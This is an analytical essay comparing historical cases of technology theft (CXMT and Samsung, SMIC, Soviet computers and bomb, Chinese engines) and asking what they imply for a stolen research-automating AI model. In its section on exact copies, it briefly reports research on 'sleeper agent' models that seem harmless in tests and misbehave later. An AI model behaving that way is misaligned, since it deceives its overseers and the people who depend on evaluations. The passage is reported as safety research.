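SMIC has since become China's leading contract chipmaker. In 2023 Huawei sold a phone with a 7-nanometre SMIC processor, which surprised many people because American export controls kept SMIC from buying the best lithography machines. The TSMC secrets of the early 2000s can't have contributed much directly to that chip, since they concerned processes many generations older. SMIC's later progress depended more on imported equipment, state investment and people such as Liang Mong-song, a former research head at TSMC who had also worked for Samsung. The early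 secrets may still have helped SMIC survive long enough to hire him.

### CXMT and Samsung's memory process

CXMT's rise has been the fastest and the most disputed. In 2016, the year CXMT was founded, Samsung became the first company to develop an 18-nanometre process for making DRAM. The work had taken five years and cost about 1.6 trillion won ($1.1 billion), according to *HBM 잘나가자 삼성·SK하이닉스에 특허공세…美 소송부터 中 기술유출까지* (권, 2026).

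South Korean prosecutors say CXMT made a plan that August, called Project Hefei, to take the process. Under the alleged schedule in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker CXMT allegedly used a written roadmap*, CXMT was to have Samsung's manufacturing recipe by September and key engineers by October. It was then to finish development in July 2017 and make 10,000 wafers a month by August 2018. The recipe describes about 600 steps, with the equipment and materials for each.

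The defendants and the prosecutors disagree about whether experienced engineers could have developed the process without the recipe. *Подробный план по краже технологий Samsung появился через пару месяцев* (Dexter, 2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, CXMT first tried to recreate the process from what former Samsung employees knew, but this was not enough. *100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다* (채, 2026) reports that CXMT's recipe was poor at first but improved quickly after the arrival of an engineer named Park, who had copied Samsung's process into 12 pages of handwritten notes. Most of the defendants say they knew of no stolen recipe and developed the process by pooling their experience and memories.

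Jeon, the main insider witness, worked at Samsung for 28 years. He said at his first trial that engineers could reproduce the recipe from memory, but on appeal he said they could not. He also testified that he was certain the recipe was Samsung's, because in 2018 CXMT ordered all the equipment for a production line at once, for 1.5 trillion won. In his view, no company would take that risk with a recipe that might fail.

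That is a reasonable inference, but Jeon planned equipment spending and said he knew nothing about the 18-nanometre process itself. He also benefited from testifying in related cases, which was one reason the Seoul High Court cut his sentence from seven years to five in October 2026, as 이 (2026) reports in *'CXMT 유출 혐의' 전직 삼성맨 2심 징역 5년 선고*. The other cases are unfinished too. Reuters reported in December 2025 that prosecutors had indicted ten more people, and in February 2026 the Supreme Court sent the case of Kim, CXMT's first head of development, back to a lower court because the acquisition, use and disclosure of the secrets had not been judged separately.

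Hired engineers matter in either version. CXMT offered them at least twice their Samsung pay after tax, and prosecutors say members of a later development team earned three to five times as much. If the defendants are right, CXMT succeeded with what its staff already knew. Even if prosecutors are right that it also needed documents, it needed people who had run the process and could make sense of 12 pages of notes. Edaily's *삼성 엔지니어 사냥 나선 中…파격지원에 업계 '비상'* (2026) reports that Chinese chipmakers are still recruiting aggressively and that companies find it hard to protect what their engineers remember.

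CXMT also lawfully acquired patents and a large collection of technical files from Qimonda, a German memory maker that went bankrupt in 2009. Even with all this help, CXMT began selling memory only in about 2019 and, by Chae's account, mass-produced 18-nanometre DRAM only in 2023, seven years after Samsung developed it.

By early 2025, CXMT was selling chips made with a 16-nanometre process, newer than the one it allegedly took. These chips are weak evidence that CXMT can make progress independently, because its later development team also included former Samsung engineers, and prosecutors accuse them of using leaked technology too.

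CXMT made 9% of the world's DRAM by revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from 5% a year earlier, 박 (2026) reports in *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장*. Samsung had 38%, SK Hynix 29% and the American company Micron 21%. CXMT's revenue was seven times what it had been a year before, but most of that growth came from a shortage caused by demand for AI data centres, which raised the whole market's revenue to 4.7 times its earlier level. CXMT's revenue was about one and a half times what it would have been if the company had only kept its market share.

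CXMT also has a technical gap that its market share doesn't show. AsiaOne's *What is CXMT and how did it become China's Dram champion?* (2026) says CXMT trails its rivals most in high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that AI processors need, and that export controls on chipmaking tools have made it harder for the company to catch up. Its market share had been 10% in the second quarter, and analysts expect it to slip further as rivals ship more of their newest memory.

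### What courts have established about Huawei

The court record on Huawei supports much narrower claims of theft than those often made about the company. Cisco, an American maker of network equipment, sued it in 2003 for copying router software. Huawei admitted that some of the code had got into its products, and removed it. The case ended in 2004 without a verdict. In 2017 a Seattle jury found that Huawei had misappropriated secrets about a phone-testing robot belonging to the mobile operator T-Mobile, but did not find that it had acted wilfully and maliciously. In 2020 American prosecutors accused Huawei of stealing from six companies, which it denied.

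*Ex-SK Hynix employee gets 18 months for leaking chip secrets* (Wang, 2026) describes a more recent case, in which a man leaked image sensor secrets to Chinese firms while looking for a job, including at Huawei's chip unit. The court convicted him and not Huawei, but his crime could easily be mistaken for the company's. Some commentators also blame Huawei for the fall of Nortel, a Canadian telecoms company that hackers had penetrated for years before it went bankrupt in 2009, but no court has found that Huawei was involved.

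The proven thefts are too small to explain the success of a company that spent about 180 billion yuan on research in 2024, roughly a fifth of its revenue. They do not rule out larger thefts that nobody has proved.

### What happened to the victims

| Victim | Loss or compensation | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| AMSC | Loss above $550 million; settlement of $57.5 million | Survived, mainly by selling equipment for power grids and ships |
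| DuPont, titanium dioxide | No agreed figure | Spun off in 2015 as part of Chemours, still a leading producer |
| Motorola | $214 million in lost profits | Revenue of $10.8 billion in 2024 |
| DuPont, strong fibre | $275 million in restitution from Kolon | Agreed in 2025 to sell the business for about $1.8 billion |
| TSMC | $375 million from SMIC in two settlements, plus shares | About 70% of contract chipmaking in 2025 |
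| Samsung | Prosecutors estimate 5 trillion won ($3.6 billion) in lost sales in 2024 | Largest DRAM maker in late 2026 |

Most of the victims were large and kept innovating, so they stayed ahead despite losing one generation of secrets. AMSC was the exception because the thief was also its main customer. Its revenue fell from more than $100 million in the first quarter of 2011 to $9 million in the second, and it eventually cut 700 jobs. Lost orders caused more of this damage than any new competitor's use of the code.

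Loss figures should be treated with caution, for the same reasons as the Pentagon's estimates after the Toshiba sale. Prosecutors first alleged that Sinovel had cheated AMSC of more than $800 million, but the court found a smaller amount. *‘수십조원 피해’ 메모리 기술 유출, 고작 징역 6년4개월… 국민 90% “처벌 강화해야”* (유, 2026) cites estimates that the leak to CXMT cost the South Korean economy tens of trillions of won. Such totals depend on how much CXMT would have sold without the leak, which is disputed.

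### Which thefts reach a court

Investigators often find thefts by accident. In the CXMT case, they found a file of photographs of Samsung's recipe in 2022 while searching servers for an unrelated investigation. DuPont learned about Liew from an anonymous tip, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Prosecution of Chinese State-Owned Enterprise for Trade Secrets Theft*. Other equally serious thefts have probably gone unnoticed.

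Trade secret thefts that reach court are not a random sample, since successful thieves are easier to notice. Companies investigate when a rival's product suddenly resembles their own, and a rival with foreign sales is worth suing. Suppose 100 firms steal secrets, and 20 of them build a successful product while 80 fail. If victims detect half of the successes and 5% of the failures, 10 successes and 4 failures will reach court. Theft would appear to work 71% of the time, when it actually works 20% of the time.

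After being caught, SMIC lost its founder and a block of shares, and Hytera spent years in court, so their later results probably understate what an undetected thief could achieve. But penalties are often mild. Hytera's guilty plea capped its fine at $60 million, although sentencing guidelines suggested $454 million to $908 million, according to Critical Comms in *Hytera pleads guilty to conspiring to steal tech from Motorola*.

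The American lawyer David Almeling and colleagues studied several hundred federal trade-secret cases and found that in more than 85% the accused was an employee or business partner of the secret's owner. Secrets therefore tend to leave with someone who understands them, so it is hard to credit a firm's later success to the documents alone. The study did not track what the accused firms went on to achieve, so it doesn't show how often theft benefits a firm.

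### Secret or ability?

Most of the firms that prospered could use the stolen secrets because they already had much of what the product required. Kolon had decades of fibre research. SMIC and CXMT had experienced foreign engineers, new factories and governments willing to fund them through years of losses. The secrets probably saved these three firms time and money, but there is no good evidence that the thefts decided whether they succeeded. Hytera is the main counterexample. It had engineers, money and customers but could not make a competitive digital radio until it took Motorola's work.

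Like CXMT, the Chinese memory maker Fujian Jinhua began in 2016 with local government money. American prosecutors accused Jinhua of stealing DRAM technology from Micron. Its partner, the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC, pleaded guilty in 2020 to receiving a stolen trade secret, but a judge acquitted Jinhua in 2024. By then the verdict hardly mattered to Jinhua's business, because the United States had barred American companies in 2018 from selling it equipment without a licence, and it never became a major producer. CXMT was able to buy the machines for its first production lines before it faced tighter export controls.

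## Comparing the cases: what separates compounding from dependence

Comparing similar followers, such as CXMT and Jinhua, can rule out explanations that a single case leaves open. Government money, for example, can't explain why only CXMT became a major producer, because Jinhua had it too.

The table compares 13 cases on eight factors that might decide whether copying compounds. "Inputs" means complementary inputs. A threshold is a level of technology that stays useful after the leader moves on, while in a race an old design soon loses its value. The entries are judgements, and some are debatable. The table leaves out Meiji Japan and the Leningrad shipyard because the evidence on them covers too few of the factors.

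| Case | Outcome | Absorptive capacity | Know-how supplied | Inputs | Speed of frontier | Access to leader | Own research | Pressure to perform | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet nuclear weapons | Compounding | Strong | Documents | Built at huge cost | Steps years apart | Main spy lost by 1950 | Grew | Very strong | Threshold |
| Soviet-bloc IBM copies | Lagging, partly dependent | Some | Manuals, software | Weak chips | Fast | Distant | Disputed | Weak | Race |
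| Japanese mainframes | Compounding in hardware | Strong | Designs, experts | Strong | Fast | Close | Grew | Strong | Race |
| Chinese steel plants with training | Compounding | Weak at first | Teaching | Soviet machines | Slow | Ended in 1960 | Grew | Weak | Threshold |
| Chinese steel plants with machines only | Gains faded | Weak | Almost none | Soviet machines | Slow | Ended in 1960 | No gain | Weak | Threshold |
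| Chinese airframes | Compounding | Some | Assembly practice | Adequate | Medium | Licence, then samples | Grew | Military demand | Race |
| Chinese fighter engines | Dependent for decades, now lagging | Weak at first | Little | Weak | Medium | Finished engines on sale | Starved, then grew | Military demand | Race |
| East German electronics | Lagging, near dependence | Some | Documents, samples | Weak | Fast | Spies until 1990 | Probably fell | Output targets | Race |
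| American chemicals | Compounding | Strong | Incomplete patents | Adequate | Unclear | One seizure | Grew | Strong | Race |
| Korean and Taiwanese chips | Compounding | Some | Teaching, hired engineers | Bought abroad | Fast | Close | Grew | Strong | Race |
| Indian medicines | Compounding in production, little discovery | Strong in chemistry | Almost none | Local, later Chinese | Slow | Distant | Grew | Strong | Threshold |
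| Hytera's digital radios | Still using stolen secrets after 17 years | Some | Code, hired engineers | Adequate | Unclear | Ended | Did not replace the secrets | Strong | Race |
| CXMT's memory chips | Gaining, not clearly independent | Some | Hired engineers, allegedly a recipe | Bought, then restricted | Fast | Continued hiring | Unclear | Some | Race |

### Matched pairs

In each of four pairs, the two cases are alike in many respects but ended differently. A factor that both cases share can't by itself explain the difference, although it may have affected both outcomes.

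The clearest comparison is between Chinese steel plants that received Soviet machines and training and those that received only machines. Giorcelli and Li found that the government did not systematically give the trained plants more inputs or different quotas. Both groups lost Soviet help in 1960, and both faced a Western embargo until at least 1978. Planners also had trouble steering help to the most promising plants, because Soviet experts had learned to run particular machines and their interpreters knew the vocabulary of particular projects. Inputs, access to the leader, the frontier and the goal therefore can't explain why the two groups' results differed, so training is the remaining explanation.

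This pair is also evidence against the idea that copying compounds only under market competition. The state owned all 304 plants in the study and let them keep only 6.7% to 15.8% of their profits between 1952 and 1983. Managers still cared most about output, yet the trained plants started to outperform the others even before the reforms that began in 1978.

Chinese airframe and engine makers had the same owner, military customer and foreign rivals, so China's general level of development and its desire for modern fighters can't explain why engines took so much longer. The two industries differed in what their workers had practised, since China assembled about 100 Su-27s from kits but planned to assemble only ten Spey engines. Engines also need special alloys and castings that airframes do not. Engine makers were short of money and specialists too, although it is unclear how much better off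 airframe makers were.

The table leaves out that engines are harder to make and take longer to test, which could explain as much as any of these factors. Comparing two different products can't rule this out. The steel plants avoid the problem because both groups received the same kinds of machines, and the IBM copies avoid it because both sides worked from the same architecture.

The Soviet bloc and Japan both copied IBM while IBM was moving fast, so copying IBM, how fast the technology was advancing and being in a race do not explain the Soviet lag. Neither does government support by itself. The University of Washington's *Computers, Inc*, which summarises Anchordoguy's history of the Japanese industry, describes how Japan protected its computer makers, funded joint research and set up a company to finance computer rentals. But the Japanese government also encouraged keen competition among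 the firms it helped.

The cases differed in chips, contact with IBM's former designers, and competition. Fujitsu developed IBM-compatible machines with the company of Gene Amdahl, a former IBM designer. The IPSJ Computer Museum's *Brief History* calls Fujitsu's M-190 of 1975 the world's first mainframe to use large-scale integrated chips throughout. Each chip had 100 logic gates, the small circuits that do a computer's basic operations. According to Fujitsu's *FACOM M-190 (1974)*, the machine had two to three times the capacity of IBM's largest mainframe. Although that figure comes from the manufacturer, the machine was clearly more than a late copy.

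Soviet-bloc engineers could also design original features. The CIA noted that East Germany's ES-1040 used three methods of speeding up a processor that no single IBM model combined. Earlier Soviet and East German attempts to use IBM's architecture had failed because their components and circuits were not good enough. Poor inputs therefore explain the Soviet lag better than a lack of design skill does, though comparing these two cases can't separate the effect of inputs from the effects of contact and competition.

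The Soviet bomb and Soviet computers came from the same planned economy, and neither programme had many foreign teachers. Early Soviet research was close to the frontier in both fields. Central planning and a general weakness in science therefore can't explain why the two programmes had different results. The remaining possible explanations are state priority, inputs, pressure and the goal. Goodman thought the Soviet military could have had more powerful transistorised computers before 1964 if it had pressed for them, but closing the gap with the West was not a high priority. Soviet factories made perhaps 3,000 M-20 and M-220 computers, the models the military used, over about 15 years, while IBM made more than 14,000 of its 1400 series in three.

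This is the least closely matched pair, because a few bombs were enough but computers had to be numerous, affordable and easy to repair. The comparison still casts doubt on the value of continued access. Soviet physicists designed a two-stage hydrogen bomb after losing their main spy, while computer engineers kept receiving IBM's documents and fell further behind.

### Which factors survive

In three pairs, the steel plants, the Chinese aircraft industries and the IBM copies, the case with the better outcome had a way to learn the process and the other did not. Some followers learned without instruction, including Soviet physicists, American chemical firms and Indian drug makers, but all three started with people already skilled in the subject. Absorptive capacity and outside instruction therefore seem to be partial substitutes. Every compounding case in the table had at least one of them.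 Having both was not enough for Hytera, which had an established radio business and engineers from Motorola.

Complementary inputs also differ within three pairs of cases: airframes and engines, the two sets of IBM copies, and the Soviet bomb and computers. A follower doesn't have to make these inputs itself if it can keep buying them, as Korean chipmakers did.

The evidence that pressure to perform helps comes from the Soviet bomb, Soviet computers and the IBM copies. The kind of pressure varied widely: Fujitsu had to win customers, while Soviet physicists feared prison. The steel plants that received training succeeded with little of either pressure. Brazil's protected computer industry and Korea's exporters also fit the idea that pressure helps, but they differed from each other in other ways too.

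The evidence that it matters how fast the frontier moves, and whether a follower must reach a threshold or keep up in a race, comes from a single comparison, between the Soviet bomb and Soviet computers. That comparison can't separate either factor from state priority. Samsung and Fujitsu caught up in fast races, so a moving frontier makes catching up harder but not impossible. India's drug industry fits the threshold explanation, since an old drug still cures patients, but the cases include no similar industry in a race to compare it with.

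Continued access has no consistent effect. Samsung and TSMC learned from foreign companies over many years, and Russian engines gave Chinese designers time to work. But East German industry had a steady supply of secrets and still lagged in electronics. Access seems to help more when a follower uses it to learn how to make the next product than when it only supplies that product.

The copier's own research grew in every case where progress compounded, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because more research is partly a sign of compounding rather than a separate cause. The Soviet nuclear programme is more informative because the government paid for a second hydrogen bomb team before anyone knew it would succeed. The best evidence that copying displaces a country's own research comes from a single country, East Germany.

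### Where the evidence clashes

Glitz and Meyersson found that spying raised productivity in East Germany, while Macrakis judged it a failure. These conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because they are based on different standards. Spying could help many industries a little and still fail in the one where the government had the highest hopes.

Giorcelli and Li found that trained steel plants made their suppliers and customers more productive. But they also cite Heblich and colleagues (2022), who compared counties that hosted the 156 Projects with similar counties that did not. In the long run, the projects reduced other production in the host counties because they had specialised too much. Both results can be right, since trained plants may have helped the factories they traded with while the projects as a whole left their counties with too narrow a range of industries. A plant's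 success in copying technology therefore doesn't prove that the surrounding economy gained.

The CIA concluded in 1980 that following IBM had removed many of the risks of developing a new family of Soviet computers, and had sometimes saved time and labour. But the CIA's earlier *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* had described the project as at least three years late, before large-scale production had begun. Time saved in design can be lost in production, as also happened with Soviet weapons.

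When such sources disagree, the broader measure is usually better for judging whether a follower caught up, and the narrower one for finding where copying helped. Neither can replace an estimate of what would have happened without copying, which only a few of the studies include.

### The limits of so few cases

The table has 13 cases, but the eight factors could combine in 256 ways even if each had only two values. Many of the factors also occur together. For example, rich countries with good chips also tend to have trained engineers and demanding customers. Adding another famous case would do little to separate the effects of these advantages.

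Soviet computers appear in two of the pairs, so a mistake about that industry would weaken both comparisons. Every pair includes at least one communist state, so the results are less certain for followers that are private firms in competitive markets. Only the steel plants come close to a natural experiment.

Hindsight can also make the argument circular, if a follower's success is taken as proof of strong absorptive capacity and that capacity is then used to explain the success. Evidence from before the copying is safer. By 1941, Soviet physicists had calculated how much uranium a bomb would need, and in 1957 few technical staff in Chinese factories had advanced training. There is much less independent evidence of what engineers at Hytera and CXMT could do beforehand.

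Famous cases are also a poor sample. According to Fujitsu's own history, many other manufacturers of IBM-compatible machines faced greater competition and went out of business. Fujitsu and Hitachi are therefore two of the companies that succeeded, and the Soviet bloc's record might look less poor when compared with that of a typical Japanese or American company that copied.

Secrecy could also bias the sample the other way. A firm that stole one design, learned from it and then developed its own products might look like an ordinary innovator, while a follower that keeps stealing has more chances to get caught. Theft could then appear to cause more dependence than it does. Nobody knows how many successes of this kind are missing from the record.

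Whether a case looks like compounding or dependence can depend on when it is judged. In 2018, Chinese fighter engines looked like a case of lasting dependence. In 2019, Gilli and Gilli wrote in The Diplomat that China lagged in engines, stealth and aerospace software. *Powering Proliferation*, by Holderness, Velazquez and colleagues, described China's attempt to build a fully domestic engine industry as having had "mixed success".

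Assessments of China's progress also depend on which country it is compared with. *Russian and Chinese Combat Air Trends*, a 2020 report from the British defence think tank RUSI, judged that China's combat aircraft industry was outstripping Russia's. Gilli and Gilli compared China with the United States, so both judgements could be correct.

By late 2025, Chinese factories were reportedly making about 120 J-20s a year, up from about 20 in 2020, according to RUSI's *The Evolution of Russian and Chinese Air Power Threats*. Each J-20 has two engines, so that rate requires about 240 engines a year, not counting spares. Newdick describes the Chinese WS-10 as the main engine of production J-20s, so China's eng 

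development lagged far behind its airframes but did not fail permanently.

This makes the cases that ended early harder to judge. The Soviet bloc copied IBM for about 22 years before the Soviet Union collapsed, and the Stasi data cover 20 years. If China's record had stopped in January 2011, when series production of the WS-10 had reportedly not begun, its engines would look like a case of failed copying, as Soviet computers do. Soviet computer makers were losing ground when their record ended, so they probably would not have recovered as China's engine makers did, but their industry did not last long enough for us to know.

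## Which lessons carry over to a stolen research-automating AI

Chinese engineers had working Russian fighter engines to study for decades and still struggled to make their own. A thief who stole an AI model's weights would have no trouble reproducing that model, because a copied file is identical to the original. Training the next model would be much harder. The thief would need know-how and complementary inputs, which did the most to separate successful copiers from unsuccessful ones in the historical cases. The thief would also need to get them quickly, because the AI frontier moves faster than the frontier did in any of those cases.

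### An exact copy

A model only has to be made once, while an engine maker has to cast every turbine blade in its own foundry, and some castings fail. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that whoever holds a frontier model's weights can run and adapt the model without investing in more research. The thief still needs software that spreads a large model over many chips, but a developer that already runs its own large models probably has most of it.

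An exact copy also includes any traps the owner put in the model. In the 1980s the CIA sent Soviet buyers altered chips and faulty plans, and a stolen model could be as hard to check as those were. The Cipher Brief mentions an experiment in which researchers created "sleeper agent" models that seemed harmless in tests and misbehaved later. A thief that used a stolen AI to build its own next model would have to take this risk or spend time checking the AI's work.

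Banerjee suggests that a developer could train its model to react to a secret phrase, which would let it recognise a stolen copy offered to the public. Banerjee also doubts that a thief could make money by selling access, since the original developer would have more chips and lower costs. A thief would therefore have good reasons to use the model in secret, but would then lack the customers who forced Fujitsu and Samsung to improve. However, a government could press a secret AI project to improve, as the Soviet government did with its nuclear programme, which had no customers either.

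### Computing power in place of uranium

A shortage of plutonium delayed the Soviet bomb, and a shortage of reliable engine parts delayed Chinese fighters. In AI research, the scarce input is computing power. A thief needs chips to run copies of the stolen AI and test the ideas they produce, and many more to train a new model.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt to show how labour and computing power combine. The rate of software progress is proportional to:

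(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

Suppose a thief has as much research labour, human and AI, as the leader but a third of the computing power. Its software improves at (1/3)^0.45, or about 61%, of the leader's pace. But AIs also run on chips, and if the shortage cuts the thief's labour to a third of the leader's, its pace falls to a third too. The exponents are uncertain, but a shortage of chips would slow research in any model where researchers have to test their ideas.

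Soviet planners needed enough uranium for a limited number of bombs, but an AI developer has to keep adding chips to stay competitive, because the computing power used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. Korean chipmakers could rely on foreign machines because suppliers were willing to sell them, whereas American export controls limit which chips Chinese developers can buy.

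Two organisations with the same model can therefore get very different amounts of research out of it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the analyst Peter Wildeford's rough estimate that AI companies use their own AIs with about 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users do.

### Know-how that the weights leave out

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that a stolen training method gives the thief a "generative advantage", because it can improve successive generations of models. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a developer trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A thief who had learned this method before its publication would not have gained a model to run, but could have improved every large language model it later trained. Chinese steel plants that received Soviet training had the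 same kind of advantage over those that received only machines.

Algorithms have been improving fast enough that a thief a year behind in methods needs about three times as much computing power as the leader to train an equally capable model. If the thief also has only a fifth of the leader's computing power, its disadvantage is 3 × 5, or 15-fold. Stealing the methods it lacks would reduce this to fivefold. Stealing only the weights would give it the leader's current model but leave it at a 15-fold disadvantage in training the next one, unless it could extract the methods from the weights or get the AI to rediscover them.

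In nuclear espionage, a few documents described a design that had taken Los Alamos two years to develop. Stealing ideas could matter as much in AI if progress depends on a few compact discoveries, but if progress comes mainly from training larger models on more chips, there is no equivalent of the bomb design to steal. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that some of the most valuable ideas in AI have been compact enough to leak in a casual conversation. One was the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind modern language models.

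Stolen ideas can also weaken controls on materials. The Western allies tried to buy up the world's best uranium ore, but the stolen plutonium design helped Soviet engineers manage with poorer ore. Similarly, better algorithms can partly make up for a shortage of chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models competed with leading American ones on several tests but used about a tenth as much computing power in training. DeepSeek still needed a lot of hardware. Its published training cost of $5.6 million left out earlier research and experiments, and analysts put its total hardware spending at well over $500 million.

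Research taste may be the hardest thing to steal, because much of it is tacit. A thief with its own experienced researchers would already have some.

A real theft might include both the weights and the methods. AI 2027's *Security Forecast* rates how well developers protect each, but Banerjee thinks that anyone able to steal the weights has probably stolen many of the methods too. The methods would then be the more important loss in the long run.

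### A frontier that moves in months

The first Soviet atomic bomb came four years after the American one and still ended the American monopoly. Four years is much longer than the current gap between leading and following AI developers. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long ago a released proprietary model had first matched the test scores of each major open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download. The best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 days when its weights were released on 4 November. Several other major open-weight models, some of them American, were about two to six months behind at release.

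Other estimates are somewhat longer. A Mozilla study found a four-month gap, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware). Ahmed (2026) warns in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the real gap is probably larger than comparisons of released models show.

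A follower this close to the frontier clearly has the absorptive capacity to use what it steals. But Banerjee points out that stealing a model already on sale gains it only a few months, and thinks an unreleased model that speeds up research would be worth much more. Even that model would lose value as the leader advanced. Developers would also tighten security after a theft, so the thief might have only one chance.

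An old model could still be valuable outside research. The Cipher Brief predicts that China would use stolen models in its military and in cyber operations against American infrastructure. A model good enough for a particular weapon or attack might remain so for some time, much as the copied bomb did. An old model loses its value sooner in research, because the thief's results have to compete with the leader's newest work.

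### Copying through outputs

Distillation, or training on another model's answers, already gives some Chinese developers a form of continued access to the leader's models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model, Claude. It said distillation could give a competitor powerful capabilities for a fraction of the time and money needed to develop them independently. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, including those three, of copying from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

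Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, and the American agencies have an interest in protecting the country's lead. The accusations also do not show how much the copying helped. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that none of the published figures measure distillation's role in China's AI industry as a whole.

A test of this dependence may be under way, however. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new defences have cut the data that distillers collect from Claude by around 90 to 99%. If other American companies do the same, developers that depend on distillation should fall further behind over the next few generations. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, and its lag was shorter than the 95 days of its predecessor, Kimi K3. This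 is weak evidence against dependence so far, because its developer, Moonshot, could have collected training data before the new defences worked.

A wider gap would not prove dependence either, because it could have several causes. Ahmed names the crackdown on distillation, export controls and China's immature chip industry as reasons Chinese models may fall behind. Embargoes on factories pose the same problem, since they often stop designs and parts at once and the effects are hard to separate.

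### When the stolen product does research

In every historical case, people did the learning. A stolen document could save Soviet physicists work, but they still had to suggest experiments and notice mistakes themselves. A research-automating AI can do both, so in the catch-up model it could raise the follower's own rate of innovation as well as its level of technology.

The best public evidence on the size of this effect comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised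 if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up.

The estimate is uncertain. It falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other developers' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026), and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Anthropic's stated reason was that the information "could accelerate other AI developers", so the company seems to think that some of its know-how would help rivals even without its models.

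Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than twice the labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why:

- Capability depends on algorithms and on the computing power used in training. The growth of training power did not speed up, so algorithms had to improve about two to three times as fast.
- Better algorithms take both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, labour has to rise by the square of that number, or four to nine times.
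- Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the figure to perhaps ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a similar figure, about 12 times. If Cotra is right, even an AI that multiplied a thief's research labour by ten might only double the thief's progress, and the thief would need enough chips to run the AI at that scale.

Tadepalli thinks AI caused less of the speed-up. If Anthropic expanded its computing power for research in step with its AI labour, AI's share of the speed-up falls below half. A thief would then gain less from the weights alone, because it would not get Anthropic's extra chips.

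A theft would raise the follower's rate of innovation for long only if the AI could do the work that the follower's own researchers could not. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers saw signs that it might soon. A follower that stole such a model in October 2026 would still have needed skilled people of its own. It would also have to use the AI to build a better successor before the stolen one became obsolete. Otherwise, it would remain dependent on stealing new models.

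These conditions may become easier to meet. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic's models from July 2026 had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. An AI that could do all of the research might work out the missing methods itself. A follower that had enough chips could then succeed with much less know-how than any successful copier in the historical cases had.

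### A worked example

Suppose a leader is 12 units of capability ahead of a follower, and the follower closes the whole gap by stealing the leader's AI. The leader then advances 2 units a month. The follower has less computing power, so it advances only 1.2 units a month with the same AI. After a year the leader has gained 24 units and the follower 14.4. The follower is then 9.6 units behind, which is 4.8 months at the leader's pace.

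Without the theft, the follower would have advanced 1 unit a month, and the gap would have grown from 12 units to 24, which is 12 months of progress at the leader's pace. The theft leaves the follower 14.4 units better off after a year. Of these, 12 come from the stolen model and 2.4 from faster research.

A thief can keep gaining from a stolen research-automating AI and still fall further behind the leader. The theft compounds in the sense that the gain grows by 0.2 units a month for as long as the thief can sustain its higher rate. But the thief also falls another 0.8 units behind the leader each month, and after 15 months it is 12 units behind again.

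The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Position after a year | At the leader's pace |
|---|---|---|
| No theft | 24 units behind | 12 months behind |
| Theft, with the rates above | 9.6 units behind | 4.8 months behind |
| Thief needs three months to get the model working | 13.2 units behind | 6.6 months behind |
| Leader speeds up to 3 units a month after six months | 15.6 units behind | 5.2 months behind |
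| Thief also advances 2 units a month | Level | Level |
| Leader slows to 1 unit a month | 2.4 units ahead | 2.4 months ahead |

To overtake a leader that keeps its pace, the thief would need to advance more than 2 units a month. METR's and Tadepalli's figures give a rough idea of how hard that would be. Suppose the leader also advanced 1 unit a month before AI sped up its research. If AI caused 80% of the leader's increase, a thief that gained the full benefit would advance 1.8 units a month. If AI caused less than half, the thief would advance less than 1.5. In both cases, it would also need extra chips, better ideas of its own or some other advantage.

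The other way to overtake is for the leader to slow down. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for developers to coordinate on the pace of frontier AI. If the thief's country did not take part, a slowdown would make an earlier theft much more valuable. Anthropic also proposes that companies publish how much of their research AI performs and how they divide their computing power. Those figures would make it easier to replace this example's invented rates with real ones.

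### Why published forecasts differ

Published forecasts disagree mostly about these rates. In *AI 2027* the thief stays behind because it advances at only half the leader's pace. The Cipher Brief expects long-term parity, which would require the thief to match the leader's pace. It argues that Chinese developers could bypass chip controls by distilling a stolen model into smaller, cheaper ones. Smaller models would help a thief run more copies on its chips, but training a new frontier model would still take a great deal of computing power.

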